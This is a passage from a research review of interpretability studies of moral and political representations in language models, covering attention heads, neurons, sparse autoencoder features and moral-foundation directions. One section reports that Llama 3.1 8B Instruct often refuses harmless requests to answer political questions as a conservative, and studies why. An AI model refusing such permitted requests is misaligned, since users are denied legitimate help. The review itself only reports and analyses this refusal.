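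A result from the pilot shows why these precautions matter. The top head of Llama 3.2 1B had a share 2.43 times as large on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. On the new pairs, the top heads of all 14 models had an average ratio of 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1. Reusing the pairs may not explain the whole drop, because in the pilot the two versions of a pair about another norm also differed by more words than the two versions of a moral pair.

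### The same heads for morals, manners and taste

For the main test, the team wrote 282 new pairs whose two versions differ by one to three tokens. The moral pairs and the other normative pairs used the same four sentence patterns. Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the team kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on the kind of standard involved. This left 80 moral pairs, 107 other normative pairs and 40 descriptive pairs, in which nobody's conduct is at issue. The annotators' moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative pairs.

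Each pair appeared once with the ending "is morally" and once with just "is". Because "is" alone rarely leads to a word like "good" or "wrong", both versions began with the sentences "A sunny day at the beach is good" and "A flat tire on the highway is bad". The team wrote down its hypotheses and how it would interpret each possible result before running any model on the new pairs.

The main result is a ratio, the located heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on the other normative pairs. Averaged over the 14 models, it was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The team had decided in advance to treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as too small to call the heads specific to moral content. Comparing moral pairs with one other kind at a time gave much the same answer:

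| Compared with | Example of a better and a worse version | Ratio with "morally" | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Taste | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 0.99 | 0.91 |
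| Description | The harvest after steady rain or after severe drought | 1.19 | 1.09 |

The heads evidently don't specialise in moral content. They don't depend on the word "morally" either, because their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads. However, the sparse autoencoder features the team located did mostly respond to the word. A version without the two introductory sentences, in which "is morally" followed the bare phrase, gave a slightly higher ratio of 1.12, still within the margin.

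The evidence is weaker for any single model. The ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with "morally" and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it. The confidence interval extended beyond the margin in about half of the models, but it did not lie entirely above the margin in any of them.

The last row of the table doesn't settle whether the heads respond only to norms or to anything good or bad, because all the descriptive pairs were about things, while the others were about people doing something. The team therefore wrote more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the located heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. With it, their share was about halfway between their shares on the normative pairs and on the pairs about things. "Normative" is therefore also too narrow a label for the heads, which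 seem to take part in evaluation generally, and somewhat more when a person is involved.

### What happens without these heads

Like steering, patching can't show that a component is necessary. To test whether the ten located heads were, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages over many prompts, which removes any information specific to the current prompt. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1%.

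Because the team had written all these pairs themselves, they also tested the heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of everyday moral judgments. In one acceptable scenario the narrator trains their enormous dog to shake hands with people, and in an unacceptable one the narrator smothers a crying baby. Removing the located heads reduced the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

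The models could still tell most of the scenarios apart. With "morally" in the prompt, the median AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, so the removal mainly made the verdicts less pronounced. The test shows that the heads matter for moral verdicts on ordinary sentences, but it can't show whether they matter more for moral verdicts than for verdicts on manners, because every ETHICS scenario is a moral one.

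The heads were also needed when the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", and when "socially" replaced "morally". The result was less clear when the model had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B. Removing the located heads then reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but the reduction was larger than for all 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Some of what these heads do may therefore be tied to producing words like "good" and "wrong".

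The ten heads are also only some of the components that produce the preference. Removing the ten heads with the largest shares, whether or not the original search had picked them, reduced the preference by a median of 41% with "morally" in the prompt. In Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2B, replacing any ten heads with their averages eliminated the preference, so the removal test provides little evidence about the located heads in particular for these two models.

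### What patching leaves open about a head's role

A component can have a large effect under patching without computing anything like a verdict. Copying the output of the first feed-forward block from the better version restored 70–80% of the gap in every model and for every kind of pair. That block mostly carries the identity of the edited word, so copying its output is close to replacing "Mocking" with "Comforting" in the prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Weight Patching* that a component may matter only because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones.

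The located heads probably gather some information from earlier tokens, but exactly what they compute is unknown. At the last token, they directed a median of 28% of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head, and they also attended more than average to the edited words. Their attention patterns were almost identical on moral and other normative pairs. Their direct effect on the answer was small (a median of about 2% of the total), so most of their influence must pass through later layers.

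The team also copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Half of the gap appeared at about the same depth for moral and for other normative pairs. The word "morally" moved this point from about halfway to two thirds of the way through the network.

### The models still register that a matter is moral

The models can usually distinguish morals from manners, even though the two share heads. Liga and colleagues gave the models five worked examples, then had them complete prompts such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81–92% of prompts, depending on the model, where guessing would give 20%.

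Even when the prompt didn't ask which of the five standards a pair involved, a simple classifier identified the standard from the output of the located heads with a median accuracy of 83%. It did just as well on the output of ten random heads, so this information, like the leanings of named politicians, is evidently available in much of the model.

To test whether the information matters, the team used a Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of the remaining layers that estimates which words an activation makes more likely. With it, they found a direction associated with words like "morality" in each of the eight models with up to three billion parameters. In seven of these models, removing that direction at one layer, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the better version by 2–11% on moral pairs. The effect on other pairs was smaller or absent.

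This is the study's best evidence for something specific to moral judgment, and it may understate the effect. The intervention changed one direction, at one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from elsewhere. Removing ten whole heads everywhere caused a loss of only about 20%, so a loss of up to 11% from one direction isn't negligible.

Neurons gave more ambiguous results. In four Llama models, the team found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5–9% and left other verdicts nearly unchanged when the prompt didn't contain "morally". The team then tested these neurons on matched situations, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt (a moral matter) or your own (a prudential one). Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the danger than to the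 moral standard. The models' activations still differed between the two cases, since a classifier trained on activations from the main pairs picked out the moral case in 90% of these matches.

### Earlier claims of moral neurons

Liga and colleagues describe several earlier claims to have found moral components. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) called neurons moral if their activation differed between moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control, and then removed those neurons. Liga and Yu (2025) looked for neurons whose activation at the last token differed most between the two versions of a moral pair, and used them to steer the model's judgment. Su and others (2025) identified "value neurons" from opposite descriptions of a value, then edited those neurons.

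These studies went beyond correlation by intervening on the neurons, but a neutral control can't separate moral judgment from evaluation in general. In the 2026 results, in the late layers of every model, the neurons that shifted most consistently when a moral pair changed from acceptable to unacceptable shifted in much the same way for the other norms, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.94. A neuron that responds to the difference between comforting and mocking a child probably also responds to the difference between greeting and avoiding a host. The neurons identified in the earlier studies may well affect moral verdicts, but the evidence that they are specifically moral is weak.

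*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) instead counts a neuron as ethics-related if an automatically generated description of what activates it matches a set rule. The paper treats whether such neurons cause moral output as a separate question that would require interventions to answer.

### Patching political stance

At least two studies have applied activation patching to political stance, though neither tested individual attention heads. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four post-trained Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to rate policy statements, and reworded versions of them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some changes reversed the meaning, such as adding "not", and others only rearranged the sentence, such as making it passive. Depending on the model and the type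 of change, up to 27% of clear answers fell on the wrong side of the scale, as when a model agrees with both a statement and its negation.

The team copied activations from the original statement's run into the reworded statement's run, always at the last token of the prompt. They measured the result as

restoration = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching)

The distance is how far the probabilities would have to move along the seven-point scale to match the original answer. If the model gives the original statement a 6 and the negated one a 2, both with certainty, the distance is 4. If patching changes the 2 to a 5, the remaining distance is 1 and the restoration is 0.75.

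Copying the whole residual stream restored the original answer best, from the middle layers onwards. Copying the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward block had much less effect. This doesn't locate the stance very precisely, because the model's prediction depends only on the last token's final vector. Copying the whole stream after the last layer must therefore restore the answer perfectly, whatever the subject. The result mainly shows the depth at which the relevant information reaches the last token. Liga and colleagues found similar depths for moral and other normative pairs, so the result shows no sign of being specific to politics. Huang and colleagues describe these places as sufficient to restore the answer, not as the origin of the shift.

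In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that four Llama and Qwen models contain "general political neurons". For each of six topics, such as crime or immigration, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then selected the 5% of feed-forward neurons whose activations differed most between the two copies. They classed neurons selected for all six topics as general and the rest as topic-specific.

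This study patched activations between models rather than between prompts. The team gave the original model and a right-leaning version of it the same question, then copied the activations of the chosen neurons from the right-leaning version into the original. Patching the general neurons moved the original model's answers to the right on all topics, while patching the neurons for one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

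The label "political" is doubtful for much the same reason as "moral" was above. About 4.35% of all neurons counted as general, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for any topic were also selected for the other five. We would expect this overlap if the method mostly selected neurons whose activations vary a lot for any reason. A comparison with models fine-tuned on a non-political contrast, such as formal and informal answers, could reveal this, but the study does not include one. The paper also does not describe patching randomly chosen neurons.

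Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, where they may only pass on changes that fine-tuning made in lower layers. To check this, Sun and colleagues propose copying a component's parameters from the fine-tuned model instead of its activations. If a neuron only passes on earlier changes, copying its parameters alone should have little effect.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues did include a random control. They froze the general neurons while fine-tuning a model to lean right on one topic, then measured how far its stance on other topics moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing these neurons reduced the average spillover score from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons gave a score of 0.69. The general neurons therefore help spread a new political slant from one topic to others. But the experiment tested a slant added by fine-tuning, and different neurons could be behind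 the model's original slant.

Nobody seems to have run the political equivalent of the moral test, which would compare contested policies with non-political matters of opinion in the same sentence frame. The moral results can't replace it, because Liga and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five annotators agreed which version was better. The attention heads they found therefore help to produce verdicts that nearly everyone shares. It is not yet known whether the same heads also determine which side a model takes when liberals and conservatives disagree.

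## Breaking political and moral directions into sparse features

An attention head or neuron in a language model does not necessarily correspond to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained on the model's activations. It learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for something recognisable, such as government regulation or physical suffering.

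### How an SAE works

Given an activation h, the SAE first computes how active each of its n features is, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f(h) = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + fₙ(h)dₙ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, fᵢ(h) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. For "Medicare for All would", an SAE might give 6 times a health-policy direction plus 3 times an American-politics direction plus 2 times a direction for unfinished clauses, with every other feature at zero. (The example is invented.)

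Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions over a large collection of activations to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁(h) + … + fₙ(h))

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the language a model writes in, describes two alternatives to this penalty. One keeps only the k most active features, and the other sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

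An SAE is trained without concept labels, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature means. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and notes that its features may not be exhaustive.

### What makes a feature moral or political

One method is to look for features that point along a direction the researcher already has. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built a direction for each of the five moral foundations. They took the average activation for about 200 short scenes that violate the foundation and subtracted the average for scenes that only break a social convention. They picked the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each direction. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had about 131,000 features, so some would be fairly close to any direction by chance.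 If the features' directions were random, the ten closest would have cosines of about 0.06. The team's comparison with a random baseline is therefore essential, and the moral features in the Llama models were well above it.

Researchers can also compare a feature's activity on labelled texts, such as moral and neutral ones. They usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through each model, collected the 40 that activated each feature most, and asked GPT-5.1 what they had in common. They let it assign a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong, and people checked the results. Among the features closest to care, one responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress. GPT-5.1 couldn't confidently assign any feature to loyalty, which the team attributes to the limited number of documents.

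The third method is to change the feature and look at the output. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a feature's direction while the model writes, then has GPT-5.1 rate whether the text has moved closer to the concept in the feature's description. The methods can give different results. According to the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a label taken from a feature's top texts may describe when the feature is active but not how it affects the output.

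### Counting features to explain refusals

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) used SAE features to explain why some models refuse harmless political requests. The study compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's post-trained Gemma 2 9B IT on two-option questions about political statements. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, especially on contentious social topics, while Gemma usually complied. Steering both models towards conservative answers made Gemma's answers more conservative but mainly increased Llama's refusals.

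Kabir proposes that Gemma has more "ideological depth" than Llama, meaning a combination of the ability to follow political instructions and a rich set of internal political features. Across 126 political statements, 18,458 features were active at least once in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama, out of about 131,000 in each SAE. On average, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features per statement as Llama.

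The paper calls these political features, but it counts every feature active on a political statement, including any that respond to commas or the word "the". The number of active features also depends on how sparse the developers made each SAE. Kabir used an SAE trained on the base version of Llama to read the post-trained version, which might affect the count too. Repeating the count on 126 recipes would be a simple check. If Gemma still had about seven times as many active features, the ratio would not be specific to politics.

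A narrower selection kept only features that were more active, or active more often, on one side of the training examples than on the other, leaving 71 for Gemma and 16 for Llama. Kabir measured how much changing each feature affected the model's top prediction after "In my opinion,". Gemma's strongest feature scored 0.88 and Llama's scored 0.25, but Llama had the higher average (0.018, compared with 0.0024 for Gemma), so these scores don't clearly favour either model.

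The feature descriptions give better evidence of a difference between Llama and Gemma. GPT-4o-mini tried to assign each statement to a political topic using only the descriptions of its active features. It confidently reported finding no topic in 69% of cases with Llama and 39% with Gemma. Gemma's features seem to have more political descriptions, which could reflect a difference between the models or between the two SAEs.

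### Whether missing structure causes refusals

Kabir tested causation by setting the 71 selected features in Gemma to zero. Refusals rose sharply on most topics, and Kabir concludes that a model may refuse because it lacks the representations needed to argue a position.

The result doesn't establish this, because removing 71 features could also have damaged the model generally. The study counted a missing answer as a refusal, and Kabir acknowledges that the altered model sometimes just failed to follow instructions. Kabir doesn't report what happens when 71 random features are removed.

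Liga and colleagues found out how much such a comparison matters when they removed 97 supposedly moral features from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The model's moral score changed by −0.099, but removing 97 random features changed it by −0.092. They had replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction before zeroing the features, so everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct disappeared as well. They later subtracted only the chosen features from the original activation:

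h′ = h − Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ, summed over the chosen features

This leaves the unreconstructed part in place.

Even if removing political features causes refusals in Gemma, Llama may refuse for a different reason. Other experiments suggest that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has learned a lot about conservative views. Kozlowski and colleagues elicited detailed conservative associations from it with a one-line persona, and when Tam steered it to the right, its output described Medicare for All as "a nightmare for taxpayers". If Llama lacked the internal structure needed to argue for conservative positions, suppressing its refusals should produce poor or incoherent arguments. Good arguments would make post-training a more likely cause of the refusals.

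### Moral features that detect a word

Liga and colleagues searched 14 SAEs, covering seven of their models, for features whose activity changed more from the better to the worse version of a moral pair than it did within neutral pairs. They found between 37 and 222 such features in each SAE. Far fewer features distinguished moral pairs from pairs about manners, prudence and other norms, which could mean that most of the features represent norms in general.

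However, the moral prompts and the prompts about other norms had all ended in "is morally", while most neutral prompts had ended in "is typically". The team therefore swapped the endings in Llama 3.2 1B and measured the average activity of the 91 features they had found in one SAE:

| Content of the prompt | Ending | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norms | "morally" | 0.108 |
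| Neutral | its usual ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

Adding "morally" to a neutral prompt raised the features' activation to 0.096, nearly two thirds of the 0.150 they reached on moral prompts containing the word. Removing the word from a moral prompt reduced their activation to almost zero. The prompt's content made some difference, but only when the word was present.

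The same thing happened with new pairs in all 14 SAEs. When the prompt ended in "morally", the features were 70–99% as active on descriptions of things like a harvest as on moral actions. Removing the word cut their activity on moral actions to 1–33% of its previous level. Compared with "morally", they responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically", about half as strongly to "socially", and about a third as strongly to "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost no effect. The features therefore respond mainly to the word at the position where the researchers read the activation.

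The team also searched the new pairs for features that distinguish moral content from other norms. The results included features for words like "stealing" and "torture", a few for abstract ideas such as injustice, and many for function words and punctuation. The team selected features using half of the pairs, then tested the effect of removing them on the other half. When the prompt didn't include "morally", removing the features weakened the models' preference for the better version of moral pairs by 5–10% in four of the ten SAEs where the test was possible, and had little or no effect on other pairs. Some features seem to contribute specifically to moral judgments, but their effect is small.

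### Why an SAE might prefer words to ideas

The penalty on activity may itself favour features for single words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which a complex behaviour usually comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in step-by-step reasoning.

Suppose a moral prompt adds 1 to the activation along a single direction for the word "morally", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that together represent what the prompt is about. Both parts have the same length, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If all the directions are at right angles, minimising the loss reduces every weight by λ/2 and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the SAE gives the direction for the word a weight of 0.8 and drops all 100 directions for the content.

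Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the surviving part of the varied content shrinks exponentially with the number of directions the content is spread over. They present this as motivation for experiments, not as a description of real SAEs, which also learn their directions during training. Still, the result suggests that an SAE may easily miss something as varied as a political outlook while picking up the slogans that go with it.

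### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can reconstruct each of two prompts fairly well and still miss the difference between them. Let d be the difference between the activations for "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child", and d̂ the difference between their two reconstructions. Liga and colleagues measured the share of the difference that the SAE captured as

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

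A value of 1 means the SAE captured the whole difference, and 0 means it did no better than treating the two prompts as identical. On the original pairs, the median over the 14 SAEs was 0.04, and values ranged from −0.27 to 0.38.

This is because the difference is small compared with the reconstruction error. In the SAEs the team examined closely, the difference was 4–11% of the activation's squared length, while the error was 16–29%. The errors on the two prompts must partly cancel, because unrelated errors of that size would push R² far below zero, but the remaining error is still about as large as the difference.

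If no feature separates comforting from mocking, the SAE may have failed to capture the distinction. For this reason, Liga and colleagues based their main causal claims on attention heads instead of features.

### How ten features can still steer a model

Yu and colleagues' steering results look much more favourable to SAEs. They added up the directions of the ten features closest to each moral foundation, scaled the sum to length 1, and measured how steering with it changed four models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the summed direction had a larger effect per unit of steering strength than the full moral direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it clearly shifted the scores for loyalty and authority, which the full direction had barely moved.

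This is consistent with the low R², because a direction can change an answer without accounting for everything that differs between two activations. Suppose each of the ten features has a cosine of 0.2 with the full moral direction, and that they are at right angles to one another. Their sum then has a cosine of 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63 with the full direction and accounts for 0.63², or about 40%, of its squared length. Steering along the sum could work as well or better if the missing 60% is mostly noise or has little effect on the answer. Also, steering only adds the features' directions to the original activation and doesn't use the reconstruction.

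Liga and colleagues compared two versions of one sentence, while Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenes to separate moral violations from breaches of convention. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each scene, which may make the resulting direction easier to match with a few features. Yu and colleagues' SAEs for the Llama models were also several times larger than Liga and colleagues' SAEs.

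The steering result is weaker evidence about what the individual features mean. The team chose the features for their similarity to the full moral direction, so their sum partly reproduces it. Steering with the loyalty features worked even though GPT-5.1 couldn't confidently connect any feature with loyalty. A direction that only made a model choose higher numbers on the questionnaire would also raise its moral scores.

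Yu and colleagues also tested each method at its own best layer. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the same nominal strength can mean a larger push at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the features also damaged general ability more. At the highest strength in the main experiments, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by up to 3.45 percentage points with the features and 0.6 with the full direction. Some of the features' advantage in that model may therefore come from disturbing it more.

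### Checks before accepting a feature's name

Ma and colleagues' tests of supposed reasoning features are a good model for political and moral ones. They started with the 100 features in each set-up that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. A reader should look for at least these checks:

- **Put the typical words into unrelated text.** When Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into ordinary text, 45–90% of the features responded, depending on the set-up. For a supposed conservative feature, one could add "taxpayers" and "liberty" to a recipe.
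- **Keep the meaning and change the words.** Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro paraphrase reasoning so that a feature went quiet, and write other text that set it off. None of the 248 features they tested this way passed. The standard may be too strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. Running the same test on features whose meaning is well established would show whether any feature can pass.
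- **Compare with the nearest alternative.** A moral feature should respond more to cruelty than to bad manners, and a partisan one more to a party's position than to any strongly worded opinion.
- **Check the reconstruction where it matters.** An average over all tokens can mislead, because the first token often has a huge activation. In Liga and colleagues' SAE for Llama 3.2 1B, the reconstruction score fell from 0.9992 to 0.831 when they left that token out. The score should cover the token under study and the difference between the two prompts.
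- **Compare the effect with that of random features.** The random features should be about as active as the chosen ones, the unreconstructed part of the activation should stay in place, and the test should use prompts that played no part in choosing the features. Steering also calls for a test of general ability at the same strength.

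## How the directions for different moral concerns relate to one another

A language model could represent cruelty, betrayal and disrespect for authority as separate things, or as different amounts of one thing, such as harm. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, while Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality traces it to perceived harm. In a model, the angles between directions can help distinguish these possibilities. The directions for care, loyalty and the other foundations should nearly coincide if there is only one moral axis, and should be close to right angles if the concerns are unrelated.

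### Testing foundation directions on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues built their five foundation directions at every layer of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The directions contrast scenes of moral violations with scenes of broken conventions, which should cancel much of what the two kinds of scene share, including a general sense that someone has misbehaved.

The team then projected Reddit posts onto the directions. People had labelled the posts by foundation, but the models saw only the text. For each foundation, the team compared the posts with that label with posts that had no moral content:

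separation = distance between the two sets of projections / standard deviation within the sets

If both sets have the same shape, this measure is the gap between their averages in standard deviations. In the seven base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a significant separation, from 0.16 to 0.71.

Statistically significant separations can still be small. The AUC was always above 0.55, but its median ranged from only 0.56 for loyalty, the worst-separated foundation, to 0.61 for authority, the best. Two bell curves with a separation of 0.16 would overlap by about 94%. The measured separations are also slightly too high, because the team used the same posts to pick the layer with the largest separation. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the moral posts scored lower than the others in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations.

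The models may still represent loyalty well despite the low figures, because a Reddit post differs a great deal from a one-sentence scene, and a probe trained on posts would probably do better. But even a large separation wouldn't rule out a single axis. If a model had only one direction for moral seriousness, all five foundation directions would roughly match it, and each would still separate moral posts from non-moral ones.

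### Steering along a whole foundation direction

Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the last token's activation, at seven strengths from −20% to 20% of the typical activation length. They measured the effect with a moral foundations questionnaire that uses a five-point scale, averaging the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with strength.

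This result shows only that, for each combination, at least one of a model's 28 to 80 layers gave a positive and nearly linear response, because the team chose a layer from among those that did. Small pushes often produce nearly linear responses, and a random direction should raise the score at about half the layers. Repeating the search with random directions would show how many of them also meet these criteria.

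The effects also varied greatly in size. The average slopes for the two Mistral models were 0.13 and 2.62, so the strongest push moved the rating by about 0.03 points in the first and 0.5 points in the second.

The main limitation in judging whether there is one moral axis or several is that the team scored each push only on the matching foundation. If pushing towards care raised the scores for loyalty and authority just as much, a single axis could explain the results.

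The team used a different direction, the average activation for care scenes minus the average for authority scenes, to test whether steering affects general values and politics. They predicted that a push towards care would strengthen values such as benevolence and weaken tradition and conformity. The shift had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases (six outcomes in 14 models). The cases are not independent, because two of the outcomes combine several of the basic values. Four models matched every prediction, including the one about politics, while the base version of Mistral 7B matched none.

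There is only weak evidence that the direction for care influences political leaning. Each model placed itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. A push towards care made only four of the 14 models more liberal, while four hardly moved and six became slightly more conservative. The strongest push moved the most responsive model's answer by only 0.14 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that post-training suppresses political self-description. But post-training can't explain all the failures, because four of the six models that became more conservative were base models.

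### Six directions and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the angles between foundation directions in three base models from the OLMo family. The study included liberty as a sixth foundation. For each foundation, it used 40 moral sentences, each matched with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 of these pairs and took its weights as the foundation's direction.

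At layer 7 of the model with about one billion parameters, the directions for the six moral concerns had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, with pairs ranging from 0.19 to 0.33. Directions found by the same procedure for six non-moral properties, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average of 0.013.

To see what a cosine of 0.26 implies, suppose that every pair has exactly the same cosine, c. Each direction has length 1, so the six have a total squared length of 6. The eigenvalues of the table of cosines show how this total divides among six perpendicular axes:

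shared axis: 1 + 5c

each of the other five axes: 1 − c

| Pairwise cosine | Shared axis | Each of the other five | Axes left after removing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.26 (the moral directions) | 2.30 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 0.99 (almost identical) | 5.95 | 0.01 | 5 |

At a pairwise cosine of 0.26, the shared axis accounts for 2.30/6, or 38%, of the six directions' total squared length. Each direction has a cosine of √0.38 ≈ 0.62 with this axis, and the remaining 62% of its squared length is orthogonal to the axis. By this measure, the model has six distinct moral directions that partly align.

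Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer, meaning that five axes are needed to cover 90% of their variance once their mean is removed. Even almost identical directions give five, as the last row of the table shows. Removing the mean eliminates the shared axis and leaves five equal ones, each with 20% of the remaining variance, so four cover only 80%. Reblitz-Richardson notes that random directions also give five, but argues that the figure rules out a collapse into a single moral detector. The evidence against a collapse comes from the low cosines instead.

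### What the shared part might be

The comparison with non-moral properties has a weakness, because the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, while tense and grammaticality are largely unrelated. Six emotions or six sports would make a fairer comparison. If their directions also had cosines of about 0.26, the foundations' shared axis would just reflect that they belong to the same domain. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared axis may instead represent emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

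The size of the shared part also depends on the method and the choice of neutral text. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 for directions taken from probe weights and 0.41 for those taken from differences of averages. By the formula above, the shared axis would account for 35% and 51% of the total, respectively. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single common pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their directions was 0.53, because each direction then included whatever distinguished the pool from the other sentences.

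A more serious doubt is whether the directions reflect the moral foundations or the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the seven-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes, using differences of averages. For the same foundation, the directions from the vignettes and from the original dataset had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41. A direction for care thus tended to be closer to the directions for other foundations from the same texts than to the direction for care from other texts.

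Part of the mismatch must be noise, since there were only five vignettes per foundation. It would be useful to compare the care direction from one dataset with the loyalty direction from the other. If their cosine were about as high as the one between the two care directions (0.19), the care directions would share nothing specific to care.

### Which concerns lie close together

Moral Foundations Theory predicts two sets of foundations. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether cosines between the foundations' directions were higher within these sets than between them, and compared the result with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two sets of three. There are only ten divisions in total, so even if the predicted one ranked first, the p-value would be 0.10, above the usual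 threshold of 0.05.

The size of the difference is more informative. In the smallest model, the average cosine within the groups minus the average between them ranged from −0.014 to 0.007 across layers, so there is no sign of the predicted grouping. A newer version of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. With seven concerns, there would be 35 ways to form groups of four and three, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.03.

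Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations and found a different arrangement, in which loyalty and authority were hard to separate in all 14 models (separations of 0.06 to 0.27). Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Some of the separations may be small only because a direction built from short scenes doesn't carry over well to Reddit posts.

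Reblitz-Richardson's cosines, however, show a milder form of the same pattern. At layer 7 of the smallest model, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair (0.33), fairness was closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26), and care and sanctity were on average the least similar to the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that care and sanctity often clustered together, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But their cosine with each other was below average at all three layers for which the paper gives full figures, so they may cluster together mainly because both are far from the other foundations.

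This agreement between different models, texts and methods makes the pattern fairly credible. Yu and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and post-training bring fairness, loyalty and authority together by rewarding compliance. The pattern also appears in base models, so post-training can't fully explain it. Texts about fairness may simply mention rules and institutions often, as texts about authority do.

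*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) did find two groups. In two models, directions computed from differences in activations had cosines 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than between them. But the paper used the newer version of the theory and grouped care with equality, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. This grouping already places one part of fairness, proportionality, with authority, so the result is compatible with the pattern above. There are only 15 ways to divide six concerns into groups of two and four, so a test like Reblitz-Richardson's could not reach p = 0.05 here either.

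### A stricter test with values on a circle

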